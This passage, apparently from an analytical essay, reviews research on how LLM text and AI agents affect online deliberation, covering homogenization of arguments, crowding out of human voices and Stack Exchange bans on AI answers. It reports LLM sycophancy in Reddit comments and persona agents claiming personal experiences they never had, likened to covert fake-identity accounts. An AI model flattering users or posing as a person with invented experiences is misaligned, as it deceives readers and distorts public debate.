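Accuracy alone doesn't make a machine a good participant, though. A bot could campaign against the evening bus using only true statements about its cost, without mentioning the hospital staff. It could also overwhelm readers with true claims. Slowing the machine down would help with that, and at roughly 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, the machine would still persuade about as well as coached champion debaters.

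The hardest objection to answer comes from the finding that people can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. A resident persuaded by an accurate AI might have believed an inaccurate one just as readily. Her opinion would be better founded, but she wouldn't have deliberated any better. Links to sources change this only if somebody follows them, though in a group one person may be enough. If one member opens the neighbouring town's accounts and reports that the minibus cost twice what the AI said, everyone in the thread can consider that.

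## Homogenization of arguments

Homogenization is a narrowing of the range of arguments, framings or styles in a debate. A discussion can be poor even when every claim in it is accurate, because all the comments make the same case. Critics of AI participation expect this to become common, since so many people now get help with their writing from a handful of similar models.

### Four things that can narrow

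In the debate about bus route 14, the wording becomes more uniform if all the comments start to read like the same press release. The range of arguments narrows if residents give fewer distinct reasons, for instance if everyone mentions congestion and nobody mentions the missing pavement. Opinions converge if residents' positions on the evening service move closer together. Fewer people are heard if night workers stop posting or nobody reads their posts.

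More people can join a discussion while their contributions become more alike. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) examined Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, users who had mainly come for answers began to write more of them, while established answerers wrote fewer. The new answerers' posts also became more similar to AI-generated answers.

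A narrower range of opinions isn't always a loss, because people can reach one by exchanging reasons and then agreeing. The human groups in Flechtner's comparison ended up slightly closer together. The harm comes when the range shrinks before people have compared their reasons, because they then have less to compare. Missing arguments matter more here than uniform wording, because the cleaner's point about the pavement is just as useful to the council in a chatbot's prose, as long as the rewriting keeps it.

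### Why range matters

The political theorist Hélène Landemore gives the best-known defence of diversity in deliberation in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012). She argues that a group's intelligence depends on its members' ability and on their *cognitive diversity*, meaning differences in how they see a problem, look for solutions and predict consequences. She holds that diversity matters more than ability when a group solves problems by discussion, and bases this on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page.

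Landemore illustrates this with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror doubts that the defendant is guilty. He has only a vague intuition and couldn't get much further by himself, but his doubt makes the other jurors explain their reasons, and together they find enough flaws in the evidence to acquit. Landemore concludes that decisions should involve more people, and that lotteries may select better representatives than elections, because picking the "best" people tends to produce a group that thinks alike.

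She accepts that the argument fails when people share the same mistakes. In a vote, errors tend to cancel out if people base their judgments on different things, but majority rule amplifies an error that most voters share. AI assistance could make shared errors more common. If a thousand residents ask the same model what to think about the bus, the council gets a thousand opinions with many of the same blind spots.

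The theorem is controversial. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticizes both the mathematics and Landemore's use of it. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* shows that the theorem's assumptions can't hold when a group chooses between only two options, as assemblies often do. *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* builds a different model, with diminishing returns to each way of thinking, and concludes that diversity alone can't show that democratic deliberation beats every alternative.

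These are serious problems for the claim that the many outperform the experts, but the worry about homogenization assumes only that a group is more likely to overlook something important if nobody brings it up. Diminishing returns even support this worry, since the fortieth comment about congestion adds almost nothing, while the only comment about the pavement could contain the fact that would have decided the matter. Fairness is another reason to want a wide range of arguments, because people who lose a vote can reasonably expect someone to have answered their objection first, and nobody can answer an objection that was never raised.

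The case against machine text is that good deliberation needs a wide range of considerations, and that adding machine text narrows the debate because it draws on a narrower range than people do. The evidence for that narrower range is strong, but it is much less clear that adding machine text narrows the debate.

### Five models, one argument

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared what people and LLMs write in answer to the same questions. The human writing was 1,039 essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a New York Times series that ended in 2018, in which several invited writers each answered a contested question in about 350 words. The team left out questions whose answers change quickly. The five LLMs were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Minimax M2.7.

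Another LLM extracted the main argument of each essay and judged whether each pair of arguments in a debate substantially overlapped. On 100 test pairs, it agreed with each of two human annotators 93% of the time. An argument counted as unique if it overlapped with no other argument in its group. Within their debate, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the LLM arguments.

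The unique rate depends heavily on the number of essays compared. Suppose five residents write about the bus. Three argue that it keeps night workers safe, one argues that it costs too much, and one argues that cutting it would increase traffic. Two of the five arguments are unique, so the rate is 40%. If only two of the essays are drawn at random and compared, the cost and traffic essays are always unique when drawn. A safety essay is unique only if the other essay is not about safety, which happens half the time because two of the remaining four are. The expected rate is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5, or 70%.

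Larger groups therefore look more repetitive, and a fair comparison has to use the same sample size for people and machines. For a group of $n$ arguments, of which $d_i$ overlap with argument $i$, the expected rate in a random sample of $m$ is

$$U_m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\binom{n-1-d_i}{m-1}}{\binom{n-1}{m-1}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that none of the other $m-1$ arguments in the sample overlaps with argument $i$. For a safety essay, with $n=5$, $d_i=2$ and $m=2$, it is 2/4. Kim and colleagues set $m$ to five, or to the number of human essays when a debate had fewer than five.

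Two features of the study probably exaggerate the gap. Each model wrote as many essays as there were human writers, but the team then chose one representative argument per model, which left out any unusual essays. The 3.4% figure therefore shows that models from different companies have nearly the same default answer, not that everything they write is the same. Editors who invite several writers to a debate also have good reason to choose people who will say different things, so those writers repeat one another far less than residents commenting on a bus service do.

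The difference is still too large and consistent to dismiss. In 61 forums of the magazine *Boston Review*, where the human replies are about 1,150 words long, 78.6% of human arguments were unique, compared with 18.4% of the models'. The human rate was higher in 58 of the 61 forums. The models could have seen many of these debates in training, but the human rate was also higher in the six most recent forums (84.0% compared with 35.6%), some of which appeared after the training data for at least three of the models ended.

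The models mostly converged on arguments that people also make. In the New York Times debates, 77% of their arguments overlapped with at least one human argument. When one debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene but giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility, and two of the nine human writers said much the same. Others wrote about religious purification, how standards of hygiene differ between cultures, and the futility of trying to control life in the suburbs. The models were also less likely to take a strong position on questions with two clear sides, doing so in 63.4% of essays, compared with 76.1% for human writers.

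### Asking for variety

When Kim and colleagues told each model to write a set of essays that differed from each other as much as possible, the share of unique arguments within a model's set rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, which is higher than the share for the human writers.

But these often differed from the arguments people had made. A typical model covered only 50 to 55% of the distinct human arguments. All five models together covered 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments made by several writers but only 67.8% of those made by a single writer. Models are therefore most likely to miss the arguments that are hardest to replace, those that only one person makes. Coverage is probably lower in practice, because a resident who wants a comment about the bus is unlikely to ask five models for a full set of essays each.

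Between 40% and 52% of the varied arguments matched nothing in the human essays. For example, one model argued that Americans are careful about cleanliness at home but careless in public. Kim and colleagues measured diversity and did not assess the quality of these arguments, but some would surely be worth raising, and an AI facilitator that looks for missing arguments could use them.

### The reasons behind the position

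Because two people can take the same position for different reasons, Kim and colleagues also compared supporting reasons in 16 New York Times debates where people and all five models had defended the same main argument. In the human essays, 41.0% of the supporting reasons were unique, compared with 9.1% for the models by default and 22.9% when the models were told to vary their essays.

In another test, closer to how people use chatbots, the team gave a model a human writer's main argument, tone and short biography, and asked it to write the essay from that person's perspective. When the same model wrote for different people who shared a main argument, only 18.4% of its reasons were unique.

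Human writers also gave more specific reasons. They pointed to Hurricane Sandy or recommended complex passwords and frequent software updates, while the models more often mentioned what "research indicates" or appealed to abstract ideas such as externalities. The Discourse Quality Index doesn't distinguish between specific and general reasons, so this kind of narrowing wouldn't lower a forum's score.

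However, the biographies contained little of what the writers knew. A cleaner who tells a chatbot about the missing pavement is more likely to see it mentioned in the result than one who asks for "a comment against the bus cut". Chatbots probably narrow a debate most when people give them only a position.

Automated judges may reinforce this narrowing of arguments. Kim and colleagues tested six, including two reward models trained on human preferences. All six favoured essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones, in 59 to 75% of debates. When a human essay and an LLM essay made the same main argument, five of the judges favoured the LLM essay in at least 89% of debates. The sixth, built to judge creative writing, had no clear preference.

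Some arguments are common because they are good, so we can't tell whether the judges are wrong without human verdicts on the same pairs. But developers train LLMs with similar scores, and Kim and colleagues suggest this may be one reason the models agree so much.

### Writing with a chatbot

Many people write with an LLM instead of having it write for them, and their own views should then limit the narrowing of arguments. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, 45 of them alone and 55 with the option to use a chatbot as they liked. About half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the people who wrote alone. The rest had it generate much of the text. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among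 people without a chatbot. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

The study assigned chatbots at random, but participants decided how heavily to use them. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness may be more likely to have the chatbot write the essay, and would perhaps have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had a chatbot with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem. It would probably show a smaller effect, because the light users differed little from the people without a chatbot.

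Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, which compared human and LLM revisions of the same drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT's release, 86 students had written essays about self-driving cars and revised them after feedback from an expert. The team gave the same drafts and feedback to three LLMs. The students had made small changes that took their essays in various directions. The LLMs made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, and used 40 to 60% fewer pronouns than the drafts. They also tended to cut personal anecdotes.

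Even a request to correct grammar could change a text's meaning. One student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. Such edits could easily remove the cleaner's account of walking home along the ring road for three weeks.

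Abdulhai and colleagues also found differences in peer review, where people may be more careful because their reputation is at stake. They compared 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, choosing papers that had one review by a person and one that a detector classified as LLM-generated. The LLM reviews were 136% more likely to discuss whether others could reproduce the work, while the human reviews were 58% more likely to criticise unclear writing. If LLMs wrote most reviews, authors would get considerably less feedback on clarity.

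Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, studied how readers perceive AI-assisted political writing. In the main experiment, 1,501 UK adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. An LLM then wrote another version from the person's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph, which the person could edit. Participants edited the LLM's version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs on 29 measures without knowing which ones involved AI.

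On 22 of the 29 measures, AI-assisted paragraphs seemed more alike than those people wrote alone, partly because the AI changed weak writing the most. Writers who had sounded unconfident gained 18.3 points out of 100 in perceived confidence, while those who had sounded confident gained only 2.6. This partly helps deliberation, because readers are less likely to dismiss a hesitant writer. But AI-assisted writers also seemed richer, better educated and less angry than they did when writing alone. A council reading such comments might think that only calm, well-off residents cared about the issue, even though the same people had written in as before.

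The AI also made people's political positions seem 4.5 points more extreme, which appears to contradict the shift towards neutral essays. A likely explanation is that the models received different input. Röttger's models always received the writer's opinion and expressed it more forcefully. A model that gets only a question, as in Kim's default test and perhaps for some of Abdulhai's heavy users, hedges. AI help could therefore move undecided people towards the middle and make decided people more extreme.

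Writers told Röttger and colleagues that they disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but warning them that the AI version could have this effect didn't make them edit more or choose it less often. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce the distortion either. Using a reward model to select less distorted versions did, but people liked those versions less.

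### More partisan, more polite

These experiments can't show what happens when thousands of people use chatbots in the same forum. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political community. It compared the months around ChatGPT's release, September 2022 to March 2023, with the same months a year earlier.

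The study measured how partisan a comment was by whether its phrases were more typical of Democrats or Republicans in the 2021 Congress. "Gun violence" counts as Democratic and "illegal immigrants" as Republican. After the release, comments by liberal-leaning users moved 0.003 further to the liberal side on a scale from −1 to 1, and comments by conservative-leaning users moved about as far the other way. Most comments are so close to zero that this shift would take a typical one into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments also became slightly less hostile and less toxic.

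Wang and colleagues attribute the partisan shift to *sycophancy*, the tendency of LLMs to agree with whatever they are responding to. Comments that looked LLM-assisted took on the political slant of the post they answered, whatever their author's usual position. This reinforced shared views between people on the same side and, to a lesser extent, softened disagreement across party lines.

The study's weak point is how it identified LLM-assisted comments. It applied the label to the 30% of comments that a detector rated least human, although chatbots can't have written nearly that many in the first three months. La Cava and colleagues' minimum estimate for r/politics never rose above 1.28%. Even if the true share was 6%, at least four out of five labeled comments came from people writing unaided.

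The size of the shift also implies that most of it came from people, who may have been adapting to the new style or reacting to the news. If 5% of comments were LLM-assisted and only those changed, each would have had to move by 0.06 to shift the average by 0.003. That is more than the total slant, 0.053, of a ChatGPT comment that the researchers print as an example. The researchers also repeated the analysis as if the release had happened on several earlier dates and found no similar polarization. This counts against some other explanations, such as the November midterm elections, but it can't rule out events after the release, such as the fight over the Speaker of the House in January 2023.

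They also did not compare r/politics with other communities over the same months. Ibrahim and Zaki warn that Reddit trends that began before ChatGPT can look like its effects. The study is a good reason to look for this pattern elsewhere, but it is weak evidence that chatbots caused it.

### Closer together and further apart

If replies do tend to echo the posts they answer, people could become more alike within each community while the communities drift apart. Suppose a town has a Facebook page for supporters of the evening bus and another for people who want lower taxes, and three members of each rate their support for the bus from 0 to 10. Over time, the ratings within each page could become more similar while the gap between the two pages' averages grows.

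| Page | Ratings before | Ratings after |
|---|---|---|
| Bus supporters | 4, 6, 8 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Tax cutters | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |

The range of opinion on each page falls from four points to two. Across the town, it grows from six points to eight, and the gap between the pages' averages grows from two to six. Someone surveying the whole town would therefore find more diversity of opinion, even though daily readers of either page would see less. The bus supporters no longer have a lukewarm member who could explain the other side's concerns.

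The r/politics results partly fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues found that the two camps moved apart, but they measured average shifts, not how much people within each camp differed, and both camps were posting in the same community. The effect may also depend on the AI's instructions. In the simulation *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), an LLM told to be neutral pulled groups with extreme views towards the middle, while one that adapted to each member's profile influenced opinions most. However, the simulated participants were also LLMs, and groups of LLMs tend to start with much less variety of opinion than groups of people.

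### Can narrow text widen a debate?

AI-generated comments can make less common arguments in a thread harder to find, even though they don't remove any. Suppose 100 residents make 20 different arguments about a bus route, and a bot then adds 100 comments that repeat the three most popular ones. If only one resident mentioned the pavement, the bot's comments cut the chance that someone reading ten comments at random will see that argument from 10% to 5%. If the residents had made only the three popular arguments, an LLM with a slightly different list could have added a new one.

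Machine text can reduce the number of arguments only by changing what people contribute. This happens when residents let a chatbot choose their reasons, copy what they read, or give up and leave. Researchers therefore have to measure human contributions separately from machine ones.

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 844 volunteers. Participants thought of creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tire or a shoe, after seeing about six examples. In some groups all the examples came from earlier participants, and in others some came from ChatGPT. People who saw many AI ideas produced a more varied set of ideas than people who saw only human ones, but their ideas were no more creative on average.

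The likely reason is that people copy one another. When they saw only human examples, their ideas became more alike as the experiment went on, and the AI's suggestions interrupted this. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that seeing AI ideas may increase diversity even if using AI to produce ideas reduces it. If so, a labelled bot that posts arguments could give a thread a wider range of arguments than a writing assistant that every resident uses in private.

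Research on creative work also suggests that mixing people and AI can help maintain variety. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks of people, AI systems or both wrote stories over many rounds. The AI-only networks had the most varied stories at first but steadily lost variety, while the mixed networks gained it and ended with the most. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) attributes this kind of result to people adding new ideas while the AI preserves continuity. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider research in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* and concluded that AI help reliably makes individual works more novel but more alike as a set, though mixed groups can avoid this loss of variety.

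None of these experiments involved politics, and that probably matters. People can suggest an unusual use for a tire without risk, and others will welcome it whoever suggests it. Political arguments come from people's interests and experience, and by default LLMs mostly offer arguments that someone has already made. An LLM is therefore more likely to add a new argument to a thread of six comments than to one of 400. People may also be less willing to take up an argument against their own side than an idea for reusing a shoe.

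Researchers could settle much of this by randomly adding machine-written comments to some threads on a local issue and not to others. They would then calculate the unique rate for the same number of human comments from each thread. A lower rate in the threads with machine-written comments would mean that those comments had narrowed the range of what people said.

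## Crowding out of human voices in discussions

Crowding out happens when machine-written contributions cause people to contribute less, receive fewer replies or less attention, or have less influence. It can occur even when the machine-written comments are accurate and varied. For example, a resident's post about a bus route may go unanswered because everyone is arguing with a bot that makes good points.

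### Displacement, discouragement and dilution

*Displacement* happens when people give machines replies and attention that they would otherwise have given one another. To detect it, researchers have to compare how often people reply to one another with and without machines in the discussion, because the total number of replies can mislead. Suppose 60 residents write 30 replies to one another about the bus. After a bot joins, they write 40 replies, but 20 of those go to the bot. Total replies have risen, but residents are replying to one another a third less often.

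*Discouragement* happens when people write less or leave because machines are taking part. The evidence would be that fewer people post, or return after their first comment, than in similar discussions without machines. An experiment that pays people to comment can't measure this well, because participants have to be free to leave.

People may leave a forum because they can ask a chatbot instead, which is different from being discouraged by AI-generated posts. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that new questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024. Many programmers had presumably found that a chatbot answered them faster, and they might have left even if nobody had posted machine-written answers on the site.

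*Dilution* happens when good human contributions remain in a discussion but readers are less likely to find them. It can happen without any change in what people write, so researchers can't detect it by counting comments and replies. They would have to record what readers open and what they remember of the debate. Dilution also affects officials who have to read every submission to a consultation.

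### Writing aids in live discussions

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, tested what happens when everyone in a small discussion can get help from an LLM. In January 2025 they recruited 680 people to represent the American population and put them in groups of five on a Reddit-like platform. Each group held three ten-minute discussions, on cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. The opening comments came from real Reddit threads.

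Each group got either no AI or one of four tools, all of which ran on GPT-4o. The team assigned the groups at random.

| Tool | What it did | Main differences from the groups without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Answered questions in a sidebar | People thought AI made them likelier to join discussions, but judged the comments less informative |
| Conversation starter | Suggested ways to begin a reply | More even participation, but comments judged less informative |
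| Feedback | Commented on a draft before the person posted it | No clear change in how informative comments seemed |
| Suggestions | Wrote three ready-made replies (agreeing, neutral and disagreeing) | More "love" reactions |

All four tools made comments longer and drew more dislikes. With the chat tool, the average length rose from about 19 words to 29.

To measure how evenly people took part, Møller and colleagues used normalized Shannon entropy. If person $i$ writes a share $p_i$ of the comments in a group of $n$ people, the score is

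$$E = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i.$$

The score for how evenly group members commented is 1 if everyone writes the same number of comments and 0 if one person writes them all. In a group of five where one person writes six of the ten comments and the others write one each, it is 0.76. Only the conversation starter clearly raised this score. No more than 19% of the comments in the groups that used it overlapped with the AI's suggestions, so the quieter members were probably writing mostly in their own words.

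The AI tools made comments easier to write, but the comments received lower ratings. The team did not tell participants whether any comment involved AI. Those in the AI groups, who knew they had a tool themselves, suspected about 40% of the others of using AI, compared with 14% in the groups without it. Some of the lower ratings may therefore reflect suspicion as well as the text.

Møller and colleagues also conclude that AI tools lower the quality of the conversation that follows, even among people who don't use them. This would be a serious form of crowding out, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from participants' ratings of the replies they received, on a scale of 1 to 5. In an analysis that adjusted for age, education and politics, ratings were 0.29 points lower with the conversation starter, a clear difference, and 0.18 lower with the chat tool, a borderline result. They were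 not detectably different with the other two tools. Everyone in an AI group had the tool, so a disappointing reply may have been AI-assisted. To show that the tools also worsen what non-users write, the study would have needed groups in which only some members had the tool, and ratings of the other members' replies.

The experiment provides only weak evidence of displacement. In the chat groups, each earlier comment in a round lowered a new comment's odds of getting a reply by about 8%, as one would expect if comments compete for attention. But the odds did not fall with the conversation starter or the suggestions, and they rose in the feedback groups. Replies prompted by the conversation starter had 35% higher odds of getting an answer than other replies in the same condition, but people chose when to use the tool and may have used it in livelier exchanges.

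The suggestions tool may have affected the content of replies. It always offered one agreeing, one neutral and one disagreeing reply, and in discussions of basic income, people picked the agreeing one 51% of the time and the disagreeing one 20%. Møller and colleagues interpret this as people avoiding conflict. People may agree just as often when they write unaided, but a tool that lets them agree with one click could leave a group fewer objections to discuss.

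### Agents that write their own comments

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) studies AI agents that join a thread as separate participants. It begins with simulations on 120 Reddit threads about entertainment, gaming, technology and relationships, all written before most people had access to chatbots. GPT-5.2 continued each thread for 15 comments. Before each comment, it read the thread so far and chose what to reply to.

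The team compared generic agents, which had no identity, with agents that had human profiles. To build the profiles, they sorted real Reddit users into 17 groups by writing style, such as long technical explanations or emotional venting, and combined each style with two age groups and two genders. This gave 68 profiles, each with five real comments as examples.

To measure the range of a discussion, the researchers used a language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers, a vector, so that comments with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. If $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the vectors of comments $i$ and $j$, the similarity of a discussion with $N$ pairs of comments is the average cosine of these angles:

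$$\text{Similarity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j}\cos\theta_{ij}.$$

A similarity of 1 means that all the comments point the same way, and values near 0 mean they have little in common. Similarity was 0.225 among the first 15 human comments in each thread, 0.541 among comments by generic agents and 0.458 among comments by agents with profiles. On Moltbook, a site where AI agents built on various models write everything, similarity was 0.321. These results fit with the narrowness of LLM essays.

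Using more agents with profiles from groups that rarely post did not widen the range, but it did change what the agents wrote about. In technology threads where four in five agents had female profiles, they wrote more about ease of use, unnoticed maintenance work and caring for relatives. Agents can therefore raise a neglected topic, though they have no experience of it to report.

The generic agents' comments were also more than twice as long as the human ones, at 79 words compared with 34, so counting comments understates the dilution. If ten such comments join 30 human ones, they make up a quarter of the comments but 44% of the words. Ten comments from the agents with profiles, which averaged 36 words, would make up only 26% of the words.

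AI agents also dilute toxic comments. An automated scorer rated the human comments about three times as toxic as the agents'. Hostility drives some people away from online discussions, so a less hostile thread could keep some participants whom AI-generated text would otherwise discourage.

### The Thanksgiving experiment

Because simulations can't show how people react to AI agents, Chakraborty and colleagues had 221 American marketing students discuss Thanksgiving memories and traditions over four days in November 2026 for extra credit. Three of the nine threads had no AI, three had generic agents, and three had agents with profiles. Students posted under invented names and had to write at least one comment. They could return later to read and reply.

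In the threads with AI, one of four agents could respond after every two human comments, so agents wrote about a third of the comments. The team told every student beforehand that AI agents might take part but did not label the agents' comments.

| Outcome | No AI | Generic agents | Agents with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who posted and got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other students, per person | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
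| Replies to agents, per person | – | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Comments per person | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Students who posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Similarity among human comments | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Felt heard (1–7) | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Suspected that an AI was present | 61% | 66% | 64% |
| Willingness to join in again (1–7) | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

Far fewer students went without a reply when agents were present, mostly because the agents replied to them. With generic agents, 73% of students got a reply. Agents replied to at least 67% of all students, so at most 6% got replies only from other students.

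Replies between students fell from 0.48 to 0.35 per person with generic agents, which is consistent with displacement. However, that is about 26 replies instead of 35 across three threads, and one unusually talkative thread could account for the difference. Replies did not fall this way with the agents that had profiles. The researchers suggest that the agents' styles explain this. Generic agents asked questions in 68% of their comments, which drew students into exchanges with them, while agents with profiles told more stories.

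Chakraborty and colleagues also conclude that fast replies keep people in the discussion, but the share of students who posted a second time was almost the same in all three conditions. Students who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, and nobody in threads without AI got one that quickly. Many of those who answered an agent would probably have posted again anyway, though, so the agents seem to have changed what students wrote in their second comment more than whether they wrote one.

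The most surprising result is that students wrote about a wider range of topics when AI agents were present. Without agents, they wrote mostly about football and Friendsgiving, a Thanksgiving meal with friends, but with agents they also wrote about games, films and other holidays. In one exchange, a student recalled the family dog eating the holiday meal, an agent asked whether there was enough left to salvage dinner, and the student replied with more of the story.

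Lower similarity could be good or bad for deliberation. If an agent asked the hospital cleaner how she gets home without the evening bus, she might mention the missing pavement, which would add a reason. But similarity would also fall if the thread wandered from the bus to parking and then to the weather. Opposing comments such as "Keep the evening 14" and "Scrap the evening 14" may well count as similar because they share a subject. The measure therefore mostly captures the range of subjects, whereas the unique rate in the comparison of LLM and human essays captured the range of arguments. The figures also rest on only three threads per condition and 15 human comments from each.

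Another problem is that the agents with profiles used "I" or "my" in 94% of their comments, often to share personal experiences they had never had. A made-up Thanksgiving story does little harm, but an agent that posed as a night worker in the debate about the bus would be doing the same thing as the accounts that used fake identities on r/ChangeMyView.

### Why the two experiments point different ways

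Møller's participants judged the comments less informative with two of the four tools and more informative with none, whereas Chakraborty's students got more replies and had broader discussions when agents were present. One reason is that the writing aids' text appeared under the names of the five participants and replaced or padded out what they would have written, while the agents added comments to those the students still wrote themselves.

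The effect of AI participation also depended on whether people were online at the same time. Five people in a ten-minute live discussion can answer one another, so AI comments just give them more to read. In a thread that people visit briefly at different times, most comments get no answer, and an AI agent can reply to them.

The studies also measured different things. Møller and colleagues asked people how good the comments were. Chakraborty and colleagues calculated how varied the discussion was from its text, and students' ratings of the experience mostly barely differed between conditions. Both results could be true of the same forum, since people could say more varied things without enjoying the discussion more.

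*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) supports this reading, because its bot was a separate participant in live ten-minute discussions. The bot broadened the range of arguments whether or not participants saw a label identifying it as AI. The wider range may therefore depend on the AI being a separate participant, and may occur even in fast discussions. However, participants found the discussions less balanced and less representative, although the actual balance of participation had not changed significantly, so people can feel crowded out even when participation counts don't show it.

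Anyone who adds an agent to a slow forum has to decide how long it should wait before replying. If it replies within five minutes, the resident who posted is probably still there to respond. If it waits a day, her neighbours get a chance to answer first, but she may never come back. Chakraborty's agents did not wait to see whether a person would reply, so the experiment can't show how much displacement a delay would prevent. An agent that answered only comments that people had ignored for a day would displace very few human replies, but it would also keep fewer people in the discussion than one that replied quickly.

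AI can also take attention away from people without posting comments. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in simulated social media feeds. People who saw AI-generated summaries wrote better comments but engaged less with the threads, and their comments became more like the summaries. A resident who reads a good summary of the bus debate may write a well-informed comment without reading any of her neighbours' comments, and she won't learn about the pavement if the summary leaves it out.

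### Suspicion as a reason to stop writing

Neither Møller's experiment nor Chakraborty's could detect much discouragement, because participants were earning money or course credit. The best available evidence for a mechanism comes from interviews in *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI writing help on forums where people with mental health problems support one another. Interviewees feared that once people knew such a tool existed, they would doubt every comment, even those written unaided, which the paper calls "authorship spillover effects". One worried that members would wonder whether a reply came from someone who had read their post.

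Such doubt arose easily in the Thanksgiving experiment. In the threads without any AI, 61% of students still thought that someone was an AI, almost as many as in the threads with agents. The consent form had told them that agents might be present, and no label showed which comments came from one. Labels on individual agents could help by giving readers less reason to suspect everyone else, but only if operators of covert accounts couldn't leave the label off.

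Suspicion does not necessarily make people leave. The students in the threads without AI reported feeling about as comfortable as the others, and they could not have told a covert agent from a classmate. But people share more about themselves in a mental health forum or a debate about local services than in a chat about turkey. Someone who describes her illness or her walk home at night may mind much more if her only audience is a machine. Some people are also reluctant to join discussions that an AI facilitates, even when it openly identifies itself.

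Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 users of question-and-answer sites and interviewed 11. They suspect that more active users are more inclined to favour strict rules and labels for AI, or to reject it altogether, while occasional users would accept whatever happens to the sites. If they are right, AI that discourages participation would drive away a forum's most active contributors first.

### Bans on AI answers at Stack Exchange

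Removing AI-generated text and seeing whether people write more is one way to test whether it discourages those who are free to leave. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) examines bans on Stack Exchange, a network of nearly 180 volunteer communities on subjects from programming to the arts. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and April 2023, 18 of them banned AI-generated answers. Moderators removed suspected ones and could suspend the people who posted them.

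The researchers matched 15 of these communities with 85 similar ones that had no ban and compared how the two groups changed over the same weeks. After a ban, the number of questions rose by 13% relative to the communities without one, which is roughly two more a week for a typical community that received about 15. The number of answers per question did not change. The share of questions that got an accepted answer (one the asker marks as solving the problem) within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from around 17%.

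In communities on life, culture and the arts, questions rose by about a quarter, and the share with a quick accepted answer fell from around 20% to 13%. Science and technology communities showed no significant change. When Ma and colleagues used a different statistical method, designed for bans that start at different times, the results remained significant for the non-technical communities but not for all communities together.

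An AI detector classified only 3.6% of the study's 230,000 answers as machine-written, though it probably missed some. It therefore seems unlikely that people stayed away because they kept seeing such answers. The ban may have worked mainly as a promise that a person would reply. That promise was worth more in communities where ChatGPT's answers were less reliable, and Ma and colleagues found that questions increased in those communities. Two people judged reliability by rating ChatGPT's answers to 1,612 past questions.

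Ma and colleagues also attribute the increase to people's wish for social contact, but the evidence for this is weaker. They split the communities by how social the language of their questions was, and estimated an increase of 11% in the more social half and 14% in the less social half. Only the first estimate was statistically significant, because the second was much less precise. The estimates don't suggest that sociable communities benefited more.

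The slower answers are a drawback, but they may not mean that the communities needed AI. After the bans, questions in the non-technical communities became longer and more subjective, and more of them came from experienced users. People also wrote longer answers. Some of the delay probably came from harder questions, which take more time to answer with or without a chatbot.

### From questions to political debate

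As in political debate, people on Stack Exchange take part voluntarily and choose whether to return. The communities where the bans had an effect are also more like political debate, since their questions often call for opinion and personal experience. If political forums respond in the same way, credibly assuring people that they will be talking with humans could bring in more participants, even where AI-generated text is rare.

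But asking a question differs from joining an argument. Someone who wants to remove a wine stain needs one good answer, and a machine may give it. A resident who objects to ending the evening bus wants the council and her neighbours to consider her view, and a machine that makes the same objection does not achieve that for her. Such a debate also has no equivalent of an accepted answer, and an eight-hour wait matters little when the council won't vote for a month.

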